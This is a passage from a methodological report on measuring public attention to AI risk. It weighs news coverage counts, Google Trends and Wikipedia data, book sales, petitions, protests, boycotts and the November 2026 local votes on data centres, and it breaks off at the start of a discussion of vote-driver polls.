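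Missing articles are getting harder to recover. Researchers look for them in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves copies of web pages. Its snapshots of 100 major news homepages fell by 87% between the first months of 2025 and that summer and early autumn, according to a Nieman Lab analysis quoted in beSpacific's *Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet after a “breakdown”*. A later Nieman Lab count, summarised in Ground News' *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, found 382 news sites blocking the archive's crawlers, up from 241 in January 2026. Many publishers worried that AI companies would take their articles from the archive as training data.

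The best protection against these changes is to plot each outlet's total number of stories by month before counting stories about AI. If an outlet's total suddenly halves or doubles, the archive has probably changed how it collects that outlet's stories, and the analyst should drop the outlet or start the series after the change. If the analyst saves the matching links and the search date, others can check whether the archive has changed since.

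### How much coverage concerns catastrophic AI risk

The broadest count of AI harms in the news covers 27 countries. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected the text of 42,853 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model found negative effects of AI in 16,312 of them and classified each effect. These are the shares of the 16,312 articles that mentioned each category:

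| Category | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | job losses, deception, election interference |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | privacy, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | over-reliance, effects on mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | child abuse material, toxic speech |
| Existential | 7.2% | extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | energy and water use |

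Existential risk came up in 7.2% of the articles on AI's harms (roughly 1,180 articles), while societal risks came up in half. The existential-risk articles made up 2.8% of all the AI articles collected and would be a far smaller share of all news. The existential category is also narrower than catastrophic AI risk, since instructions for making chemical or biological weapons fell under content safety.

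Two people coded 1,060 of the effects by hand and agreed almost perfectly, but the model matched them much less well, with an average F1 score of 0.60 across the original categories. The researchers kept the six categories with recall of at least 70%, although precision in some was only in the low to mid sixties. At 65% precision, the model would overcount a category by 8% if its recall were 70%, and by 38% if its recall were 90%. Errors of that size could not account for a gap between 7% and 51%, but they could easily produce smaller differences between regions or types of outlet.

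Existential risk was mentioned in 9.0% of articles from European outlets, a similar share in the Middle East, and the lowest share in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it in 9.1% of their articles and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%. Left-leaning outlets covered environmental harm more, at 2.4% compared with 0.7%. These differences are modest, and the mix of outlets varied a lot between regions.

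The six-country study used different categories, taken from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that combines dozens of lists of AI risks. Of 7,893 American articles on AI's harms, 37.3% covered socioeconomic and environmental harm and 31.1% covered malicious use. But right-leaning outlets covered malicious use more often (43.1% of their articles) than socioeconomic and environmental harm (25.7%). Under the same label, right-leaning outlets wrote about people making AI "woke", while left-leaning outlets wrote about AI spreading far-right content.

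A category called "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in 20.0% of the American articles, but it covered more than catastrophic AI risk. In this category, left-leaning outlets discussed chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm and loss of control. Catastrophic AI risk needs its own code from the start, because analysts can't separate it from ordinary failures using the totals alone.

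Shen's study shows that automated labels can also go wrong in the other direction. The software compared the main words in each *Journal* topic with the MIT definitions and gave the safety category no weight, even though one of the articles was about a leading AI scientist's fear of human extinction. The series labelled "misinformation" peaked mostly during news about AI regulation, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Anyone reading only the labels would conclude that the *Journal* had stopped covering AI safety and had become preoccupied with false information.

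Comparisons between countries also need a baseline for tone. Piper and Pearman found that North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to teach cautionary lessons than those from China, India and the Middle East. When they adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. North American outlets were more negative in general. About 33% of their AI articles were negative, compared with 41% of a sample of their articles that mentioned AI but were about something else. An index of alarming AI stories would therefore rank North America high partly because of its outlets' general tone.

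Piper and Pearman's dataset of articles ends in September 2024, and both datasets collected by Allaham and colleagues end in October 2024. All three predate the data-centre disputes of 2026, so the environmental share in particular is probably out of date.

### What editors choose and what companies supply

A news count measures what editors decided to publish, and company news prompts much of their AI coverage. *An industry-led debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) found that nearly 60% of articles about AI in British outlets centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. The study predates ChatGPT, and coverage of harms may depend less on companies than AI coverage as a whole does. But reporters can still mention risks when they cover a product launch, so AI risk stories can peak when companies release products.

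Researchers can code each story for what prompted it as well as which risk it covers. The prompt could be a company announcement, an accident, a piece of research, a government action or a campaign. If coverage rises only when companies launch products, the rise is weak evidence of growing public worry. Coding the prompt also helps in judging whether coverage comes before legislative action, since a hearing generates stories of its own.

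Shen treats the rise in the *Journal*'s coverage as evidence of growing public attention. But the *Journal* is written for business readers, and Gallup's technology category was still at 1% in September 2026.

### How stories change what people say

Correlations between news coverage and public opinion do not show whether editors influence the public or respond to it. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, avoided this problem by randomising when outlets published stories. They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets over several years, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. In each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about the same subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, jobs or climate. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then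 randomly picked one of them for the stories to run. Because the week was chosen at random, a surge of public interest could not explain why the stories appeared when they did.

They ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016. On average, about three extra articles increased the number of Twitter posts in the whole policy area by 19.4% on the first day. Over the week, people wrote 13,166 additional posts, or 10.4% of the week's total. The paper's abstract gives this increase as 62.7% of an average day's posts. The number of different people posting rose by 23.9% on the first day, so the increase did not come only from the same users posting more. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position. By the sixth day, the effect on the number of posts was about zero.

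This is strong evidence that news coverage causes public discussion, and the effect is large for a few articles in small outlets. However, the 11 policy areas did not include AI, and the researchers mostly chose weeks when they expected little other news, so three articles might prompt less discussion during a war or an election. Posting about an issue is also a much weaker sign of concern than ranking it above the cost of living.

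A news story can also inform people without changing their views. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 15,232 readers of Focus Online, a large German news site. Readers saw either a true story or a false version of it on what looked like the site's homepage. Of those who saw the true story about crime, 68.5% knew that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one. The effects on political attitudes and policy preferences were close to zero for all four topics. The experiments did not measure salience, but they are a good reason not to treat more coverage as more support for regulation.

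### Whether existential headlines distract from present harms

Some critics argue that coverage of existential risk draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about one of three topics, which were AI's existential risks, its immediate risks and its benefits. All participants then rated various outcomes of AI.

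The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first study, participants rated AI as more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points. The best evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms comes from the second study, in which ratings of how much those harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the third study, with 4,800 participants, found a small, statistically insignificant increase.

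Participants in every group in the third study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) use message tests with 1,063 respondents to argue that campaigners will mobilise more people by talking about jobs, relationships and mental health than about extinction. Several of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so independent replication would be useful.

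Hoes and Gilardi's results make it unlikely that a few headlines about existential risk strongly distract readers from AI's immediate harms. But in the main results, people rated the two kinds of harm separately and did not have to choose between them. Distraction might also happen elsewhere, if editors have room for only one AI story or legislators have time for only one AI bill. The low share of existential risk in the 27-country study suggests that it was not displacing much other news.

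The participants also saw the headlines only once. Months of similar stories could have a larger effect, or people could get used to them and stop reacting. A better test would be to send people different AI headlines over several weeks, wait a few days, and then ask them, without mentioning AI, to name the most serious problems facing the world.

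## Using search and page-view data

Unlike news counts, which reflect what editors published, search data show what people chose to look up. No interviewer prompts these searches, so question wording cannot affect the result, and the data are available for every day. Searching also takes a little effort, which is why Bromley-Trujillo and Poe used it to measure attention in their study of state climate policy. But the same search terms can come from someone who fears AI, someone doing homework about it or someone trying to log in to a chatbot.

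### How Google calculates the numbers

Google Trends is a free tool that tracks interest in search terms back to 2004. As Google explains in its help pages, the tool uses a sample of searches because the full set would take too long to process. It divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, then rescales the results so that the highest point equals 100. If $s_t$ is the number of sampled searches for the term in week *t*, and $T_t$ is the number of sampled searches for anything at all that week, then

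$$\text{score}_t = 100\times\frac{s_t/T_t}{\max_u\,(s_u/T_u)}$$

A score of 50 means that the term's share of searches was half its highest share in that download. The score doesn't measure how many people searched, and it can fall while searches for the term rise if searches for everything else grow faster. The denominator is also much broader than in a normal agenda share, because it includes searches on unrelated topics such as recipes and football results.

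Google does not publish the size of its sample. Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons (2025), in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, report that they emailed Google to ask how the sampling works and got no reply. Because the sample varies, downloading the same series on different days can give different numbers. The differences tend to be small for common terms over long periods, but two downloads for a rare term can trend in opposite directions. Hölzl and colleagues recommend downloading the same series on many days (their example is 20 in a row), averaging the results and reporting how much they varied. If the downloads vary a lot, it is better not to use the series.

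### Comparing separate downloads

The rescaling sets each series' peak to 100, which makes it easy to compare two series that otherwise have nothing in common. In this invented example, ten times as many people search for "AI layoffs" as for "AI takeover", and "dance" gets a steady 50 searches per million.

| Invented example | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI takeover", searches per million | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
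| "AI layoffs", searches per million | 20 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| "AI takeover", score when downloaded alone | 50 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| "AI layoffs", score when downloaded alone | 50 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| "AI takeover", score when downloaded with "dance" | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| "AI layoffs", score when downloaded with "dance" | 40 | 80 | 60 | 40 |

Downloaded alone, the two series are identical. Adding "dance" to both downloads puts them on the same scale and recovers the tenfold difference. This works because Google divides every term in a download by the same maximum, so the maximum cancels out when an analyst divides one term's score by another's:

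$$\frac{\text{score of term}}{\text{score of anchor}}=\frac{\text{share of term}}{\text{share of anchor}}$$

The Trends website compares up to five terms at once, so an analyst with a longer list needs an anchor, a term included in every comparison. A good anchor is steady and moderately popular. Weiss and Binder (2026), in *Comparing the ‘Most Important Problem’ Measure of Issue Salience and Google Trends*, tried several for a German study. They chose "Dance" because shopping terms such as "Amazon Prime" fluctuated too much and "medicine" was far more popular than the political issues they wanted to measure. Trends rounds scores to whole numbers, so a very popular anchor can hide changes in rarer terms. With an anchor at 2,000 searches per million, "AI takeover" would score between 0.1 and 0.2 before rounding, and Trends would not show its changes.

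The same problem affects one term downloaded for two periods. Suppose searches for "AI takeover" jump to 16 per million in week 5. A new download would give the first four weeks scores of 13, 25, 19 and 13, although searches in those weeks haven't changed. Adding each month's new scores to an old file therefore produces a series whose scores aren't comparable. In July 2025, Google (2025) announced a test version of a programming interface that keeps the same scale across requests. It covers a rolling window of about five years, so by late 2026 its data started no more than a year before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Google initially gave access to only a limited number of testers, and the interface still does not provide the number of searches.

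### Terms, topics, places and periods

Trends offers both search terms and topics. A term covers searches containing the words the analyst types. A topic also includes misspellings, acronyms, translations and related phrases that Google selects. Weiss and Binder used topics because they were matching broad survey categories such as immigration, and choosing every phrase themselves would have meant making many more decisions. Hölzl and colleagues prefer terms because nobody outside Google knows which searches a topic includes or whether the list has changed. In one test, a topic sometimes scored lower than a single keyword it was supposed to include, which should be impossible.

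Terms are a better choice than topics for AI risk, because a general topic such as artificial intelligence would mix searches about harm with searches about products. The analyst should publish the exact search, including any quotation marks, and explain the choice of words. *An easier way to explore Search trends with Gemini* (Kalush, 2026) describes how Google's AI model helps users of the redesigned Trends page find related searches to compare. These suggestions are useful for a first list, but an analyst still has to check what each one measures.

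Scores are less reliable for smaller places because they have fewer searches. A national series for "AI layoffs" might be usable even when the one for Wyoming is mostly zeros. Trends also can't compare places and dates in the same download, so an analyst has to rescale the data to make a table of states by month.

Trends gives less detailed data for longer periods, with hourly scores for up to a week, daily scores for up to about nine months and weekly scores for up to five years. For a longer daily series, Hölzl and colleagues recommend a method by Massimiliano Caporin and Francesco Poli. The analyst downloads each month's daily scores separately, calculates each day's share of its month, and multiplies that share by the month's score in a single download covering the whole period. If March scores 80 and April 40, a day with 5% of March's searches gets 4 and a day with 5% of April's gets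 2. The analyst then rescales the whole series so that its highest day equals 100.

### Why "ChatGPT" is too broad and "AI extinction" too rare

Many people type a website's name into Google to get to it, so searches for "ChatGPT" include people opening the chatbot to write an email. Others want to know what it costs or why it has stopped working. Search volume for "ChatGPT" therefore mostly measures use of the product, and it would rise even if nobody were worried about AI. Adding the term to an index of AI risk would make the index follow OpenAI's user numbers.

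A phrase such as "AI extinction" is much closer in meaning to catastrophic AI risk, but people may search for it too rarely to measure. Google shows a score of 0 for any term below an undisclosed minimum number of searches, so a zero can mean that few people searched for the phrase or that nobody did. When a positive score follows a run of zeros, searches may have risen only slightly, but enough to cross the threshold.

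Even positive scores for rare phrases can be false. Google adds random noise to protect people's privacy, and the rescaling magnifies it when there are few real searches. AAP FactCheck's *Bondi attacker search data is static not a conspiracy* describes how people took search data for an attacker's name as evidence of a conspiracy. Google told the fact-checkers that spikes in such rare terms may not represent any searches. A graph of "AI extinction" could likewise peak at 100 in a week when hardly anyone searched for the phrase.

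Scores for rare phrases are also easier to manipulate. Google filters out most automated searches but deliberately leaves some in the data, because removing them would alert the people responsible. A campaign might need very few searches to change the score for "AI extinction", far fewer than it would need for "inflation".

The simplest remedy is to use monthly national data and combine several phrases, such as "AI extinction", "AI takeover" and "will AI kill us". A plus sign is supposed to combine terms, but Hölzl and colleagues found that it did not seem to work when they submitted their paper, so it needs testing first. If it works, the combined score should be at least as high as that of any single phrase in the same download, apart from sampling error. Another method is to download scores for a common word alone and for that word combined with the rare phrase, then subtract the first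 from the second. This also needs a working plus sign, and rounding can still hide the rare phrase. If the monthly national series is still mostly zeros, Google Trends cannot measure the phrase.

### Wikipedia page views as a cross-check

Wikipedia page views avoid the scaling problem because they are absolute counts. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes daily view counts for each article since July 2015 and separates human readers from the bots it detects. If an article on existential risk from AI normally gets 2,000 views a day and gets 6,000 a day for three days, that is 12,000 extra views. An analyst can add those views to another article's or compare them with last year's without an anchor. The counts also show interest as low as a few hundred views, which might appear as zero in Trends.

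Page views are also less ambiguous than searches, since a person who opens an article on existential risk from AI is probably not trying to log in to ChatGPT. But the standard counts for English Wikipedia include readers everywhere, so they can't measure American attention alone. Wikipedia counts views by page title, so the analyst has to add together the views for a renamed article's old and new titles. An article can also gain readers because Wikipedia's front page linked to it, or lose them when editors move its content elsewhere. To measure agenda share, the analyst should divide views of the AI risk articles by views of a fixed set of articles on other issues.

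If Google Trends shows a spike in searches for "AI extinction" and views of the matching Wikipedia article stay flat, the spike is probably noise. If both rise, people almost certainly looked the subject up, but the data do not show why. The two sources are not fully independent, because many readers reach Wikipedia through Google. If Google starts answering a question at the top of its results page, Wikipedia can lose readers even if interest in the question is unchanged.

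### How well searches match surveys

In *Internet search data and issue salience*, Mellon (2014) tested search data against answers to Gallup's "most important problem" (MIP) question in the United States. Search data could measure the salience of fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism, but worked less well for other issues.

*Making Inferences About Elections and Public Opinion Using Incidentally Collected Data* explains Mellon's three-step method in more detail. First, a search term has to look plausible. The analyst then checks which searches the term includes, since "jobs" might pick up people looking for work or for a film about Steve Jobs. Trends lists the main related searches, and the analyst can exclude the irrelevant ones. Finally, the remaining series has to follow the survey series over time.

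Only about a third of the terms that looked reasonable passed the other two steps (5 of 20 in the United States, 5 of 12 in Spain and 14 of 39 in the United Kingdom). Some words had several meanings, and people sometimes used different words for the same issue. Weiss and Binder add that the issues whose terms passed were clearly defined and likely to make people look for information. For example, drivers may search for petrol prices whenever they rise, but a voter who considers political corruption the country's worst problem may have nothing to look up.

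Searches for "AI" seem likely to fail for the first of these reasons, since the term covers products, jobs, schoolwork and extinction. Researchers also can't yet do the final step properly, because Gallup's technology category has barely moved, leaving almost no variation to compare with searches.

Even if the category started to rise, a correlation with rising searches would not be enough to validate the search terms. Searches for AI and for pickleball could both rise for several years and still be unrelated. Mellon therefore checked the series for long-term trends and seasonal patterns before comparing them. Hölzl and colleagues also suggest comparing the chosen terms with random ones. If searches for "pickleball" predict worry about AI as well as searches for "AI takeover" do, the correlation is not evidence that the chosen terms measure that worry.

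*Capturing Curiosity* (Ripberger, 2011) tested a search measure against a different standard, *New York Times* coverage of health care, global warming and terrorism, and found that the two agreed. This is weaker support for using searches to measure the public agenda, because if people look up whatever is in the news, searches will match news coverage even when the public's priorities have not changed.

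### The German comparison

Weiss and Binder compared searches with two surveys from the German Longitudinal Election Study, one of 10,030 people in October 2023 and one of 1,118 people in November. In both, respondents named what they considered the country's most important political problem. The researchers matched the answers to Google topics and collected search data for the same days.

In both surveys, about half of respondents named immigration and integration. Price levels and climate policy came next. None of these issues ranked near the top of searches, where war, coronavirus and tax led in both periods. In October, only energy and the economy were in the top ten for both the survey and searches. Weiss and Binder conclude that Google Trends cannot replace the survey question, at least in Germany.

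Immigration passed Mellon's test in America but ranked low in German searches, even while half of Germans called it their main political problem. The countries and years differ, but the studies also used different tests. Mellon tested whether searches for an issue rose and fell with survey answers about it, while Weiss and Binder tested whether the most-searched issues were the ones people considered most important. Searches can pass the first test and fail the second because every issue has its own normal level of searching. People look up tax, for example, because they have to file a return. Events can also raise searches, and in the autumn of the German study, Germany had a wave of respiratory infections and war had just broken out between Israel and Hamas.

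The breadth of the topics also affects the ranking. "War" could include searches about history, while "Affordable housing" is much narrower. Weiss and Binder had to drop "School" because it dominated the results, probably because of everyday searches by parents and pupils. "Education" stopped returning data partway through the study. Other reasonable topics could have produced quite a different ranking, though it seems unlikely that any choice would have reproduced a survey in which half the country gave the same answer.

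If Americans search for AI more than for inflation, that is no evidence that they consider AI more important. A rise in searches for a specific harm, measured with the same search terms throughout, is much better evidence that attention to that harm has grown.

### What researchers usually fail to check

Hölzl and colleagues reviewed 360 social science studies that used Google Trends and were published before the end of 2021. Of these, 58% gave a reason for their choice of search terms, and 35% tested whether the terms measured what they were supposed to. Only 7% checked whether another download would give similar results, and 15% acknowledged that Google users might not represent the whole population. Four studies did all of these things.

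Only 22% of salience studies tested validity, a lower share than average. Peer review made no significant difference, so a published paper is not necessarily safer to copy than a working paper. In 24% of studies, the reviewers could not find all the basic settings, such as the place or time unit. Without them, the data would be impossible to reproduce. Readers therefore usually cannot tell whether a study's results are right, though this does not mean that most are wrong.

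### An index built from 20 search terms

Combining many search terms reduces dependence on any single phrase. In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) combined 20 search terms into a monthly index of American interest in AI from January 2014 to December 2023. They built the index to study how AI patents relate to public interest, and they describe it as a measure of broad public AI salience.

They collected each term separately, so the scores had no common scale. To fix this, they subtracted each term's average from its scores and divided by its standard deviation, which measures how much the term usually varies. They then used principal component analysis, which summarises many series with a few. The first component is the weighted sum of the 20 series that captures as much of their combined variation as possible. It would capture 100% if all 20 rose and fell in perfect step, and 5% if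 they were unrelated.

The first component captured 58.8% of the variance, so the terms had a lot of movement in common. But the method can't identify the cause, which could have been growing public concern or more students taking courses in machine learning. The result therefore doesn't show that the terms measure salience.

The list is a bigger problem for anyone interested in AI risk. It includes "computer vision", "reinforcement learning", "robotics" and "ChatGPT". Only five terms are clearly about harm or efforts to prevent it: "deepfake", "AI ethics", "AI bias", "AI regulation" and "AI surveillance". None concerns extinction, loss of control or losing a job. Researchers could use the index to study interest in AI as a technology, but it has poor content validity for AI risk and none for catastrophic AI risk.

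The index also leaves out some of the most relevant movement. Rafe and Das used only the first component in their main index, but a second component, which accounted for another 13.1% of the variance, separated the later surge in searches about generative AI and governance from earlier patterns. For the final test, they also set the weights with data up to December 2022, when ChatGPT had been public for just over a month. This was right for a fair forecasting test because it kept later information out of the model, but it means the weights mostly reflect how people searched for AI before the chatbot boom.

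To check the index against a survey, they compared it with the share of Americans who told Pew that they had heard a lot about AI. The correlation was 0.57, which sounds respectable until one learns that it rests on three points. With so few, the usual test statistic is

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}=0.57\sqrt{\frac{1}{1-0.57^2}}\approx 0.69$$

and the corresponding p-value is about 0.61. In other words, if the index and the survey were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would still turn up about 61% of the time. Three points would need a correlation above 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.57 would need about 13 independent points.

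A correlation of 0.57 can occur even when the index moves in the wrong direction. For example, if the three surveys had found awareness of 20%, 25% and 30% and the index had read 20, 60 and 43, the correlation would be 0.57, although the index fell between the second and third surveys while awareness rose. Even a perfect match would have shown only that the index follows awareness, which is different from salience. Rafe and Das call the comparison descriptive and list having only three data points as a limitation, so the main risk is that someone else will cite the index as a validated measure of salience.

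### Signs that a series has stopped working

Entertainment or a product often causes a sudden spike in searches. A film about a rogue AI could send people searching for "AI takeover", and a new chatbot could raise searches for almost every AI term at once. Analysts should keep a calendar of releases and read the related searches for each spike. Irrelevant searches are less of a problem when their volume is steady. Hölzl and colleagues mention a study in which searches for "God" closely matched how religious different American areas were, even though many people were looking for the video game *God of War*. But when searches are tracked over time, a spike caused by a new game in the franchise could be mistaken for a rise in religiosity.

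Changes to Google's system can look like changes in public attention. Google began suggesting ways to complete a search in 2008, which may have pushed people towards popular phrases. It improved how it locates searches in 2011, and it changed how it collects Trends data at the start of 2016 and again at the start of 2022. The last change came less than a year before ChatGPT, and Google has not explained its effects. It could therefore distort comparisons of AI searches before and after the chatbot boom if they include data from before 2022. Researchers can check for this by looking at unrelated terms. If searches for "dance" and "weather" jump in January 2022 along with searches for "AI risk", the cause is probably a change at Google.

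The words people use can also change. During the pandemic, people searched for "coronavirus", "covid" or "pandemic", and searches for any one of these could fall because people had switched to another. Someone worried about AI might search for "AI takeover" one year and "superintelligence" the next. It helps to review the search terms at fixed dates and keep tracking the old ones alongside the new, so that any break in the data is visible.

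People's shift from search engines to chatbots is the hardest change to correct for. Someone who once searched for "is AI dangerous" may now ask ChatGPT, and Google Trends doesn't record that question. People interested in AI were probably among the first to switch, so searches about AI could fall more than searches about other issues even if interest in AI is rising.

Google disputes that search is in decline, and its *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* reports that people are searching more than ever with its AI features. Google has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but even if it is true, search data could still understate public worry about AI. Google's *AI Mode U.S. Insights* describes people using its conversational search for open-ended questions and follow-ups. People word the same worry in many ways when they ask longer questions, so a fixed list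 of short phrases will increasingly miss it. More searches about everything else would also lower AI's share of the total.

A survey could ask people where they last looked up something about AI and where they last looked up something about inflation. If the share using chatbots grows faster for AI than for inflation, a fall in searches about AI is poor evidence that the public has lost interest.

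## Purchases, donations, boycotts and local votes

Buying a book about AI risk, donating to a campaign or spending an evening at a protest takes more money or time than looking the topic up, so someone who does one of these things probably cares more than someone who only types a question. But most people are put off by the money or time required, so these acts are good evidence of how strongly some people feel but not of how many feel that way.

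A simple model shows why. Suppose person *i* acts when

$$v_i + r_i > c$$

Here $v_i$ is how much the person values doing something about AI risk, $r_i$ is whatever else they get out of it, such as entertainment or company, and $c$ is the money, time or trouble it takes. Counting the people who acted gives the share above the threshold, but not how far below it everyone else is. In a hypothetical town, 20 people would each pay $100 to reduce AI risk, and 600 would each pay $10 to reduce crime. If a campaign for each cause asks people for $30, the AI campaign gets 20 donors and the crime campaign gets none, even though reducing crime is worth three times as much to the town in total.

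People who act can also hold more one-sided views than everyone else. Udinmwen (2026), in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.*, reports that 90% of public comments at hundreds of local government meetings opposed data centres. In exit polls that November, 76% of voters opposed one in their community. The meetings may have been held where opposition was unusually strong, which could explain part of the gap. But people who don't mind a data centre also have little reason to attend a meeting to say so.

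### Turning an act into a measure

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book is clearly about catastrophic AI risk, so it is a good example of how to use sales as an indicator of salience.

The analyst first defines the act to be measured, here buying a copy. The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, but a rank only compares a book with others on sale that week and does not reliably show how many copies sold. BookScan, a commercial service that collects sales data from American retailers, is a better source for print copies. First-week sales still need careful interpretation, because the authors had asked supporters to order early to help the book onto bestseller lists.

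Dividing the book's sales by all adult non-fiction sales in the same weeks gives its market share, which is comparable to an agenda share. Dividing them by the adult population gives the share of the public who bought the book, which will be tiny for almost any book.

Then the analyst lists rival motives, the $r_i$ in the model. People buy books out of curiosity, to argue with the authors or to give as presents. Most buyers of this one presumably wanted to read about AI risk, but a sale doesn't show that the buyer was worried before opening the book or agreed with it afterwards.

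The last step is to compare the figure with one for the same act on another issue. A reasonable comparison would be sales of David Wallace-Wells's *The Uninhabitable Earth* (2019), about climate change, over the same number of weeks after publication. A single book can sell well because of its author or cover, so comparing sales of all new books on the dangers of AI with sales of all new books on climate change is safer.

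### Signatures, donations, protests and cancellations

Signing a petition takes little effort. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed. Anyone in the world could sign, but even if all the signers were American, they would be only about 0.04% of the country's adults. Most almost certainly signed because of AI risk, though not necessarily catastrophic AI risk, since the statement also mentioned economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties. The institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models got more than 30,000 signatures. The increase could mean that more people cared, that the institute had learned to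 reach more people, or that a ban on superintelligence was easier to support than a pause.

Donations are harder to fake, and the motive is usually clearer. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, mainly because of catastrophic risk, so people who give it money very probably share that concern. But the total amount donated is a poor guide to the number of supporters, because one wealthy donor can give more than a thousand ordinary members. American non-profits report total contributions in their public tax filings, but not the number of donors. Membership totals are also unreliable, because joining an online community is often free. A much better measure would be the number of people who gave at least $20 in a year, especially if compared with the same number for a climate group of similar age.

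Protests show most clearly that an action can require great commitment but involve few people. PauseAI's protests outside AI companies' offices in 2023 and 2024 typically drew a few dozen people. In September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. His strike is very strong evidence that he cared about catastrophic AI risk, but very weak evidence about the public. For larger events, organisers and police often give widely different turnout estimates, so an analyst should record a range and divide it by the number of people who attended a protest on any subject in the same country and month. The analyst also needs to check attendees' motives at the event, because a march "against AI" can bring together people worried about extinction, copyright and their electricity bills.

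The QuitGPT campaign of 2026, which urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, is the weakest of these indicators. Its organisers objected to immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's technology and to a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Donald Trump. The campaign grew after OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon. Some participants worried about surveillance or autonomous weapons, which are AI risks, but many objected to the company's politics. In early March the campaign claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. That total included people who had signed up on its website or shared its posts, so it is not a reliable count of cancellations.

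A better measure would be paid cancellations above the normal monthly rate, divided by all paying subscribers. The natural comparison is a boycott unrelated to AI, such as the Disney+ cancellations of September 2025 over the suspension of Jimmy Kimmel's talk show. It would also help to know what people did after cancelling, because someone who left ChatGPT for another company's chatbot gave up very little and probably wasn't trying to slow AI down.

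### The data-centre votes of November 2026

Far more people took part in the local votes on data centres. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, published by the election reference site Ballotpedia, that the side favouring limits won 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November 2026. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have allowed or supported them. They had also favoured limits in all six local votes held earlier that year.

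Voting on a local measure takes almost no extra effort for someone already in the booth to choose a senator, so the results describe a much broader group than petitions or protests do. Getting a measure onto the ballot takes more effort. In Wilmington, Ohio, after the council rezoned about 546 acres for data centres, residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on all four rezonings. Lundry (2026) reports in *Data Center Doldrums* that about 80% voted to overturn them, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

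"Forty of 41" makes opinion look more uniform than it was. Four of the 41 contests were the Wilmington rezonings, which were all part of one dispute. Vote shares are more informative. In Lundry's wider list of 47 measures, the restricting side won 46 and received 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. That total is well below 1% of the turnout in a normal midterm, and it counts some people more than once because their ballots had several measures. The places weren't a random sample, and 21 of the 47 measures were in Ohio. But the national exit polls found about as much opposition, so the choice of places probably doesn't explain the result.

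The size of the victory varied with what the ballot asked:

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on wanting data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power threshold | 14 | 71% |
| Rule on process that never mentions data centres | 5 | 51% |

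(The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, made developers who wanted certain tax breaks provide a financial guarantee, and passed with 87%.)

Lundry concludes that voters reject a data centre they can picture. That is plausible, but different towns voted on different measures, so differences between the towns could explain some of the variation in results. The restricting side's one defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, is in the last group. About 75% of 430 voters there rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. They may have disliked the extra procedure without wanting a data centre.

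### Voting on an issue and choosing a candidate by it

A week after the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said in a *Newsweek* webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Anyone citing the figure should first get the exact question and list of options from Cygnal.

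Other polls also found that few voters put the issue first. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports a survey of 3,000 midterm voters by Navigator Research, a progressive pollster. The cost of living was the top motive, and health care, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also influenced people's votes. Yet voters in the survey preferred the progressive position on AI policy to the conservative one by double digits (Navigator Research, *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave*, 2026). Cygnal found a similar contrast. When it asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

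Questions that let voters credit several issues gave much higher figures. Lundry collected most of these results:

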